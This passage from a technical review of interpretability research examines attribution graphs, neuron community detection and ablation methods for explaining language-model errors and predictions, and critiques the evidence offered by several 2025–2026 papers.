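A statistic can predict errors without describing their cause. If a model makes more mistakes in long solutions, the number of tokens predicts mistakes, but shortening the solutions wouldn't necessarily prevent them. Timing is also a problem, because CRV's default graph comes from the last token of the step. By then the model has already written the mistake, so the graph may reflect the mistake's consequences.

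Zhao and colleagues also traced the graph from the last token of the previous step, before the model writes the step being judged. AUROC was 85.95 for arithmetic, 68.66 for Boolean expressions and 70.32 for GSM8K. They describe a consistent advantage for the later graph, but the earlier one did better on four of the nine combinations of dataset and measure. The arithmetic result is good evidence that some of the signal exists before the mistake, though that signal may come from how hard the next step is rather than from a fault in the computation.

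To look for causes, they changed individual transcoder features. Both interventions they report corrected the model's answer, but they don't say how many they tried, so the success rate is unknown.

In the first case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1, which gave the correct answer, −41.

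These experiments show that the two features can affect which operation the model writes, but they are weaker evidence that an abnormal graph caused the errors. A last-layer feature for multiplication probably makes the word "Multiply" more likely, and without it the model may choose the next most likely word. In the first problem, addition was the obvious alternative. It would have been useful to change random features of similar strength as a control, and to check how often the original change makes a correct step wrong.

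The classifier also can't identify a multiplication feature by itself, because it receives totals and averages and, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't use the meanings of individual features. The researchers used CRV to decide where to look, but they had to search the graph themselves and judge which feature seemed out of place. The successful repairs therefore depended on their interpretation and don't show that density or betweenness has any causal role.

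*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds one type of attribution graph for the next token and another for a linear probe, which reads a concept from the model's internal vectors. Removing features that mattered to the probe lowered its score but mostly left the generated tokens unchanged. Removing features that mattered to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and had almost no effect on the probe. The same graphs' overall statistics predicted the probes' accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.84$), so a graph can predict what a probe detects even when the features in it have little effect on what the model writes.

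### Errors in lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It applies the same approach to individual lines of code, but it isn't independent, since Zheng Zhao co-wrote both papers. Gemma 2 2B solved programming tasks in three languages, and GPT-4o labeled each line as correct or incorrect.

| Language | Best baseline, AUROC | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language |
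|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 51.42 | 79.89 | 53.18–55.42 |
| Java | 57.52 | 68.06 | 58.74–62.15 |
| C++ | 59.07 | 72.21 | 57.10–59.33 |

Within one language, the statistics again predict errors better than the eight baselines do. But none of the baselines was trained on labeled lines of code, which gives CodeCircuit an advantage. A trained classifier can learn, for instance, that a loop condition is more likely to be wrong than a line that defines a function. A classifier that sees only the type and position of each line would be a useful baseline.

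The scores are too weak to support He et al.'s claim that transfer between languages is robust and due to universal patterns of error. Most are within five points of the best baseline, and the Python-trained classifier does worse than that baseline on C++. This is surprising because all three languages used the same set of programming problems.

The paper illustrates its causal argument with one example, a binary search in which the model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1". Setting one feature to zero corrected the line. The paper interprets this feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic and mentions that amplifying other features also worked, but it doesn't report how many attempts were made or how many succeeded.

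### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can still give a wrong answer when the documents contain the right one. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) uses attribution graphs to investigate why. As in GraphGhost, each node represents a token at a layer, and the contributions of its transcoder features are added together.

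Guo and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B Instruct on three datasets whose questions require combining several passages (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue). For each dataset, they compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer was correct.

| Statistic | Graphs of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Longest directed path | Longer |
| Average degree | Higher |
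| Density | Higher |
| Groups of three nodes with no edges among them | Less common |
| Groups of three in which two nodes point to the third | More common |
| Highest PageRank of any node | Lower |

They also found that correct answers used more features in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while incorrect ones relied more on early layers. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper and better-connected computation, and that wrong answers depend too heavily on a few nodes. Qwen3 8B showed similar patterns.

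The six statistics are not fully independent. With 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, the average degree is 20 and the density is 0.10. Doubling the edges doubles both numbers and, if the edges are placed at random, lowers the share of groups of three nodes with no edges between them from about 51% to 21%. The highest PageRank tends to fall as a graph gets larger, because all the scores add up to 1. A difference in the number of nodes and edges, perhaps due to longer answers, could therefore produce much of the pattern.

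Guo and colleagues also interpret the three-node groups inconsistently. They define a branch as two nodes pointing to a third, so that information comes together. Later they take the higher number of branches as evidence that nodes distribute information to several others, which is the opposite pattern.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images and found little difference in depth. The average path had 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers concentrated slightly more activation in a single feature, which fits the idea that wrong answers depend on fewer nodes. A classifier using five graph statistics had an AUROC of 68. The similar depths suggest that a connection between depth and correctness may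 not hold generally, though this isn't a failed replication because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of depth.

Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from a graph whether the answer was correct. Its average accuracy on balanced test sets was 11.53% higher than the only baseline, in which the language model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No". The network received each token's role as well as the graph's structure, so it could have learned from the number of answer or document tokens. A baseline using those counts, or a probe trained on hidden states, would better test whether the graph is necessary.

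Guo and colleagues examined 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages. Correct answers had more attribution from question tokens to other question tokens, especially in the first eight layers, while incorrect answers had more attribution from question tokens to answer tokens that matched the documents. In the early layers, the researchers therefore multiplied attention weights among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they tried to strengthen the link between the question and the generated answer, also by a factor of 1.5.

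Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. This experiment is more informative than correcting one selected answer, but Guo and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately or compare them with random changes of the same size. They also evaluated the intervention on the questions they had used to design it.

The paper describes the third change as strengthening attention from question tokens to generated tokens, but the causal mask prevents question tokens from attending to anything generated later. If implemented exactly as written, the change would multiply weights of zero and have no effect. The improvement would then come entirely from the early layers, where paying less attention to distracting documents might be enough to explain it.

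## Finding communities of neurons that act together

Community detection looks for groups of nodes that do a job together. Whole-graph statistics miss these groups because they reduce a computation to a few totals, and rankings such as PageRank miss them because they score nodes one at a time. The groups that community detection finds depend on how connections are defined. The simplest definition connects neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

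### Correlations within a layer

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, borrow this idea from brain imaging. They run a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and record one layer's vector at every token. Each entry of the vector is a node, so a layer of GPT-2 Small has 768 nodes. The weight of the edge between entries $i$ and $j$ is their Pearson correlation over the tokens:

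$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k (H_{ik}-\bar H_i)(H_{jk}-\bar H_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (H_{ik}-\bar H_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (H_{jk}-\bar H_j)^2}},$$

where $H_{ik}$ is the value of entry $i$ at token $k$ and $\bar H_i$ is its average. The correlation is 1 if the two entries always move together in proportion, −1 if they move in opposite directions, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Zheng and colleagues call these nodes neurons, but they are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

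They then trained probes to predict the model's perplexity on a text using only the correlations. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For GPT-2, the better probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 on new texts, meaning that it accounted for 91% of the variation in perplexity. The same kind of probe reached 0.39 using activations instead. Small Pythia and Qwen models gave similar results. With only the strongest 1% of the edges, $R^2$ was still above 0.6.

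The comparison is uneven, because an activation vector in GPT-2 has 768 numbers and the correlation matrix has 589,824. The probe may also be detecting the type of text and predicting its usual perplexity. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues could predict the subject of an exam question from its graph, so the graphs contain information about the type of text.

They also looked for hubs, the nodes with the highest degree. They averaged the graphs of all their texts for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the top 50 nodes. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. To test whether hubs matter, they set the top 1% of nodes by degree in a middle layer to zero at every token and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. They tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by 45.4% in the smallest and 69.8% in the largest. Zeroing random nodes lowered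 accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the nodes with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%, but always by less than zeroing the hubs did.

These drops appear to be relative. A model that starts at 80% and loses 69.8% of its score ends up at 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. If all five models ended up near that level, the larger ones lost more only because they started higher.

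The experiment shows that the hubs matter, but it doesn't establish Zheng and colleagues' further conclusion that models use the graph's structure. Setting an entry to zero removes both the information it holds and its correlations, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A correlation also has no direction, since $\rho_{ij}=\rho_{ji}$. In this graph it doesn't correspond to any transfer of information, because the entries of a layer's vector don't feed into one another. Two entries can correlate because an earlier neuron writes to both or because both respond to punctuation.

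A single unusual token can produce a correlation too. In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream take huge values at the first token, the usual attention sink. Suppose two entries vary independently over 499 tokens with a standard deviation of 1, but both equal 100 at the first token. Their correlation over all 500 tokens is 0.95. Such entries would be hubs in every text, and setting them to zero might do damage by disturbing the sink. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation. It is probably incomplete, because removing the entries with the highest activations did less damage than removing the hubs.

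They also leave open whether their graphs contain communities. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for communities among transcoder features in two small Gemma 3 models. It connects features in the same layer that are active together, measured over a million tokens, and reports that the resulting communities have interpretable meanings. It also finds that the networks resemble the brain's cortex on four standard measures. Even with this resemblance, features that are active together may have no effect on one another.

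### Features that activate together across layers

Edges between nodes in different layers can at least be given a direction. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) connects two SAE features from adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their correlation over the tokens of a prompt is above 0.9. Each edge points to the later layer, so its direction reflects only the order of the layers.

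Short prompts easily produce high correlations. If "China" appears once in a prompt and two features are active only on that word, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever the features do. The graph therefore tends to group features that respond to the same words. Deng and colleagues removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, then treated each connected piece of the remaining graph as a component. They used no null model, so these components are not communities in the strict sense.

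However, the paper does include interventions on the components. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China component set to zero, its top answer was "Madrid" at 39%, followed by other European capitals. The intervention removed the information about which country was meant, but not the information that the answer should be a capital.

They then suppressed one component and amplified another to make the model give a specific new answer, such as Nigeria's capital when asked about China. The table shows how often this worked when they changed the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as "capital of"), or both.

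| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These conditions are favorable because Deng and colleagues tuned the strength of the intervention and, for the country facts, selected the components whose removal changed the answers in the most sensible way. But the test prompts were worded differently from those used to build the graphs, so the components weren't tied to one template. The experiment is good evidence that some components hold information about a country or a relation. It provides little evidence about the individual edges, because it doesn't test whether one feature activates the next.

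The components also included features that a search by name would miss. No feature in the components from prompts about Spain had a published description that mentioned Spain.

### Communities of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used much larger nodes in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. Each node was a module, such as the weight matrix that computes an attention block's queries, in one of three Llama-family models of about 7 billion parameters each.

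The researchers connected the modules through skills such as reasoning and working memory. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to list the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned the model once for each dataset, removing the weights that seemed least necessary. A module's score for a dataset is the share of its weights that remained, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy. If 60% of a module's weights remained and accuracy changed by 0.1, the score is $0.9\times0.6=0.54$.

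Combining these scores with the lists of skills gives every module a skill profile. The weight of the edge between two modules is the sum, over all skills, of the product of their scores. For example, modules with profiles of (3, 1) and (2, 2) have an edge of weight $3\times2+1\times2=8$. An edge means that two modules matter for datasets that ChatGPT labeled with similar skills, not that information passes between the modules.

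Bhandari and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as this increases the number of edges inside groups relative to a null model. They found communities of modules and communities of skills that relied on similar modules. The skill communities did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, executive function and language. Changing the pruning method or the amount of pruning didn't improve the match.

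Each community of modules had a distinct mix of skills, with p-values below 0.05. These p-values are less informative than they seem because the edges came from the skill profiles, and grouping modules with similar profiles naturally produces groups whose profiles differ.

In a more useful test, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the modules in the community associated with a set of skills, and compared this with fine-tuning an equal number of random modules. The community's weights changed more, but the model's accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning all the modules gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that skills in these models are spread widely, as in the brains of birds and small mammals. The result fits that view, but fine-tuning tests where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where it already performs one.

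### Connecting neurons that influence the same predictions

Li and Subramani found that prompts for the same task had few neurons in common, so human task categories may be a poor guide to the groups of neurons a model reuses. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead look first for MLP neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then ask what those neurons do. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are about as sparse a basis as SAE features, which gives some support for using neurons as nodes. However, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

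The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 chosen to include behaviors that probably depend on few neurons. At the last token of each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by a gradient and ignored the sign of the result:

$$\text{score}=|h\,g|,\qquad g=\frac{d\log P}{dh},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much the log probability of that token would change if the neuron were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6.

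Most of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to addition in layer 18 also scored highly. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for sums of numbers and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons in total. They left out the last two layers because influence there is spread over more neurons. For each pair of neurons, they then counted the prompts in which both were kept.

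Raw counts would mostly connect common neurons, since two neurons that each appear in 20% of prompts will often appear together by chance. The researchers therefore use a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above the count expected from the neurons' individual frequencies. The example below uses the square root of the expected count as the standard deviation.

| Pair | Prompts with each neuron | Expected together | Observed together | z-score |
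|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular neurons | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 410,000 | 16 |
| Rare neurons | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 313 |

The popular pair has 410 times as many prompts in common as the rare pair, but the rare pair's connection is much stronger. The graph includes a pair only if it shares at least five prompts and has a z-score of at least 8.

### Splitting the graph with Leiden

Shilov and colleagues divide the graph into communities using the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain. It starts with every neuron in its own group and moves neurons between groups as long as this raises a total score. It then splits any group whose neurons are poorly connected to each other, treats each group as a single node, and repeats the process.

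The total score they chose is the Constant Potts Model. In its standard form, it is

$$\sum_C\left(w_C-\gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2}\right),$$

where $w_C$ is the total edge weight inside community $C$ and $n_C$ is its number of neurons. Every pair inside a community costs $\gamma$, so merging two groups pays off only if the average edge weight between them is greater than $\gamma$. With the z-scores in the example as edge weights, the rare pair would stay together at $\gamma=256$ and separate at $\gamma=512$, while the popular pair would separate even at $\gamma=32$.

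A single value of the resolution $\gamma$ would suit some groups and break up others, so the researchers run Leiden at six resolutions, doubling $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024, and pool the results. They keep communities of up to 128 neurons. They also remove 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer for more than 20% of the prompts. Katz and Belinkov's regularization neurons in GPT-2 were similarly active on nearly every input.

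### Testing a community

Up to this point the method has only found neurons that tend to score highly together. To find out whether a community does anything, Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero at the last token of new prompts and measure how much the model's prediction changes. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

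where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the intervention. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and the intervention lowers its probability to 50%, the divergence is 0.69. Lowering it to 82% gives 0.2, and lowering it to 0.7% gives about 5.

A community must pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers, which can be all or only some of the layers it spans.

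| Test | Neurons set to zero in these layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The sufficiency test is meaningful only alongside the layer test. If the model still performs well with every neuron in a layer removed, it will also perform well with only the community kept, so any community would look sufficient.

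"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here because the attention heads, the MLP neurons in all other layers, and everything at earlier positions continue to work normally. A community that passes the test can replace the other MLP neurons in its layers for one prediction, but it could not produce the prediction alone.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after the article "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that it is active for most uses of the word. To check this, the researchers tested six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an".

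| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six neurons took away most of the top token's probability, which had averaged 0.57. For example, the model completed "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons it predicted "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an". Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers left most predictions almost unchanged.

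Removing the six neurons changed the typical prediction more than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. This may be because the other neurons still promote words that suit the sentence, many of which start with a consonant. A few prompts were barely affected, mainly common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the rest of the phrase may be enough to determine the next word.

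Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because most neurons have little influence on any given prompt. Removing six high-attribution neurons from outside the community would have been a harder test. But random neurons also can't explain the sufficiency result, which is more surprising than the removal result.

### Redundancy within communities

Shilov and colleagues next examined what each of the six neurons contributes. They took 100 prompts on which the community passes the tests, removed all other MLP neurons in the community's layers except the always-on ones, and tested all 64 subsets of the six. The table gives the average divergence for some of these subsets and identifies each neuron by its layer.

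| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron has by far the largest effect of any neuron tested alone, but the other five can replace it almost perfectly, and two of them come close. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result, which Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting.

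A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model must choose between a word that starts with a vowel and one that starts with a consonant. The rest of the model favors the consonant word by 4 logits, and each of six neurons adds 2 logits to the vowel word. With all six neurons, the vowel word leads by 8 logits and the consonant word has a probability of 0.03%. Removing one neuron raises this to only 0.2%, removing three raises it to 12%, and removing all six raises it to 98%. The vowel word therefore remains the prediction after three neurons are removed, even without self-repair. The experiment doesn't rule out self-repair, though, because the later layers were still working.

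Ablating the six neurons one at a time in this setting would therefore give each a score near zero, even though together they determine the prediction. Tokens that carry the same information cause the same problem, which is why some researchers turned to Shapley values. Neuron community discovery partly avoids the problem by keeping the top five neurons in every layer, however small their scores.

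A seven-neuron community in layers 23 to 27, which copies a name from earlier in the text, has an indispensable neuron in layer 23. Removing that neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The graph doesn't show which communities are redundant and which have an indispensable neuron, because its edges record only how often two neurons have high scores on the same prompts. To find out, a researcher has to remove the members in different combinations.

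### The range of communities

The method found thousands of communities, many with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. The table shows how removing each of these communities affected one prediction.

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 9 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Copying a name | 7 | "should check the", after a mention of Delta.exe | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
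| Adding | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (88%) | four (65%) |
| Multiplying | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |
| Suppressing "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

The wrong answers are usually plausible. Without the multiplication community, the model still writes a two-digit number of about the right size, so other parts of the model must supply the approximate answer. In the last example, the community suppresses a word, but a ranking based on absolute attribution alone could easily make it seem to support that word.

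Shilov and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-terra classify 5,281 communities from one resolution. It classified 42.3% as handling common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% as suppressing particular words. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, because a rule such as the one for "an" applies often. Retrieval and computation, which include copying, facts and arithmetic, accounted for 3.7% of the communities and 2.9% of the prompts.

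The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Even so, most of what the method finds seems to concern the choice of a particular word, and much less concerns the kind of multi-step reasoning that GraphGhost was meant to trace.

### Coverage and the shuffled baseline

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if at least one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. By this standard, the communities explain 10.3% of new prompts. The share falls to 8.7% if the same community must pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it must pass in at least twelve. Limiting communities to 16 neurons instead of 128 lowers the one-layer figure to 6.7%.

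Some communities could pass by luck, because the method tests thousands of communities, each in many combinations of layers, and needs only one success per prompt. To measure this, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones.

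Shuffling the communities is a much better control than removing random neurons, because the shuffled communities also consist of influential neurons. The comparison shows that the grouping itself matters, but also that a fair share of the coverage doesn't require the right grouping, perhaps because one powerful neuron is sometimes enough to pass the tests.

In the same run, the results depended heavily on how the graph was built. Choosing the top neurons by activation alone produced communities that explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. Choosing them by gradient alone gave 6.3%, and using the product of activation and gradient gave the full 9.94%. For this purpose, knowing which neurons are strongly active together is of little use without an estimate of their effect on the prediction. This is a reason to doubt that communities in correlation graphs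 like those of Zheng and colleagues would pass similar tests, although those graphs use different nodes and edges and were not tested directly here.

### What the method can miss

All the attributions and interventions apply to the last token of the prompt. For "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions before others add them at the equals sign. The current method can find only the neurons at the equals sign. GraphGhost follows contributions back through earlier tokens, but it merges every occurrence of a token and doesn't separate the neurons.

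Leiden also puts each neuron in exactly one community at a given resolution. If a neuron helps with both addition and dates, the algorithm has to put it in a community for one of them or form a community that mixes the two. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but only between communities from different runs.

The results of a single run depend heavily on the choice of resolution. The best resolution explains 5.7% of prompts, while all six together explain 10.3%. Adding eight more raises the total only to 10.4%, so pooling largely solves this problem. The choice of prompts is harder to deal with. A neuron pair needs at least five prompts in common, so a behavior that is rare in the data may not appear in the graph. Shilov and colleagues suggest that models may have small groups of neurons dedicated to frequent tasks that need exact answers, but they acknowledge that frequent behaviors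 are also the easiest for their method to find.

For these reasons, the 90% of prompts without an explanation may include many that do depend on a few neurons, as well as many for which no small group exists. Coverage alone can't distinguish these cases.

A community is an unordered list of neurons. Shilov and colleagues expect that some communities are circuits whose members carry out successive steps, while the members of others repeatedly push the prediction in the same direction. The six neurons for "an" look like the second kind. Because the graph's edges are undirected, distinguishing the two kinds would require a different experiment, such as removing an early member and checking whether the activations of the later ones change.

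## Testing graph rankings by intervention

A node's rank should match the effect of removing it if the contributions in the graph are additive and the rest of the model works the same way without the node. Transformers often violate both conditions. A highly ranked node whose removal has little measured effect may therefore be unimportant, or other components may be compensating for its absence.

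### Two inputs with the same edges

Suppose node B reads from two inputs, A1 and A2, each of which is 0 or 1. There are at least three ways B could combine them:

- **Either suffices:** $B=\min(1, A_1+A_2)$
- **Both are needed:** $B=\max(0, A_1+A_2-1)$
- **They add up:** $B=(A_1+A_2)/2$

In all three cases, the graph has the same two edges and B is 1 when both inputs are 1, so only interventions can distinguish the cases.

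| Intervention | Either suffices | Both needed | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A1 when both are present | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Remove both | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Add A1 when neither is present | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 |

In-degree and unweighted PageRank are the same in every column. Shapley values don't distinguish the cases either, because each input gets 0.5 in all three. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs when either one suffices, so it fails to identify them. Averaging the gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) identifies both, but it gives each input 0.5 in all three cases.

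Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They compare ordinary patching, which they call noising, with denoising, which inserts a normal activation into a run on the contrasting prompt. Noising one edge at a time finds AND edges but misses OR edges, while denoising does the opposite. A search that leaves earlier removals in place finds one of two OR edges, depending on the order in which it tests them. If it removes A1 first, removing A2 then turns B off, so the search keeps A2.

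Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 Small and classified edges by which search found them. On the indirect-object task, removing a second AND edge did little further damage, but removing a second ADDER edge did much more. Removing one OR edge did little, though this partly follows from the classification, since the noising search had missed those edges. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different ones. The labels depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND edges.

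The six neurons for the word after "an" are closer to an OR gate, since any five of them were enough in the tests by Shilov and colleagues.

### Compensation by later layers

In the example, B's rule stays the same when an input disappears. With self-repair, later components of a transformer also change what they write.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the most likely token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. But in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller for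 most prompts and layers.

The difference arose because a later attention layer contributed more to the prediction, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cannot explain this because the model was trained without it.

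Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Self-repair varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. For some tokens, ablating a head that had supported the prediction even improved it.

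Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller too and the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. This smaller drop doesn't require any other head or neuron to change its output. Attribution graphs that hold the normalization scale fixed omit this effect.

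Later work suggests that some of the apparent repair occurs because ablating a layer also removes an opposing effect that was already there. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output, even without any ablation. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, and the average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. If a layer adds 1 to a logit and the next subtracts 0.3, removing the first may lower the logit by only 0.7, because the next layer no longer makes its correction. GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern, so its self-repair needs another explanation.

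*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another and found both backup and the release of an opposing effect. As more heads were removed, backup components contributed more, while the heads that suppress copying weakened until their opposing effect was almost gone. The effect of removing a head therefore depends on which others have already been removed.

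*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that a vision model's compensation for an ablated block depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. It compared block ablation with changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. The result may not carry over to language models, but the same control would be easy to use there.

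Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect doesn't refute a node's high rank, which describes the intact model rather than one that has adapted to the node's removal. But self-repair can't excuse every ranking that fails an ablation test. If a node is important and has backups, removing it together with them should do more damage than removing a similar set of low-ranked nodes.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

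An ablation replaces an activation with another value, and the choice of value determines what information it removes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the current prompt, averages 4.5 on prompts for the same task, and is 2 on a contrasting prompt.

| Replacement | Change in activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | Does the model need this output at all? |
| Task average | −0.5 | Does it need what is particular to this prompt? |
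| Value from the contrasting prompt | −3 | Does it need what differs between the two prompts? |

All three answers can be correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation in the indirect-object task tests both the step that produces a name and the step that selects Mary. Mean ablation over similar prompts with other names preserves the first step, so it tests only the second.

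*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention, and some doses push the model's activations outside their normal range.

Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices affect results for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task. The original test replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Replacing edges instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially, while using resampled values or ablating at every token position lowered it. A score can exceed 100% because the ablation can also remove components that work against the correct name.

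Even the order of averaging changed the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the original 87% did not show, and some were in the tens of thousands of percent.

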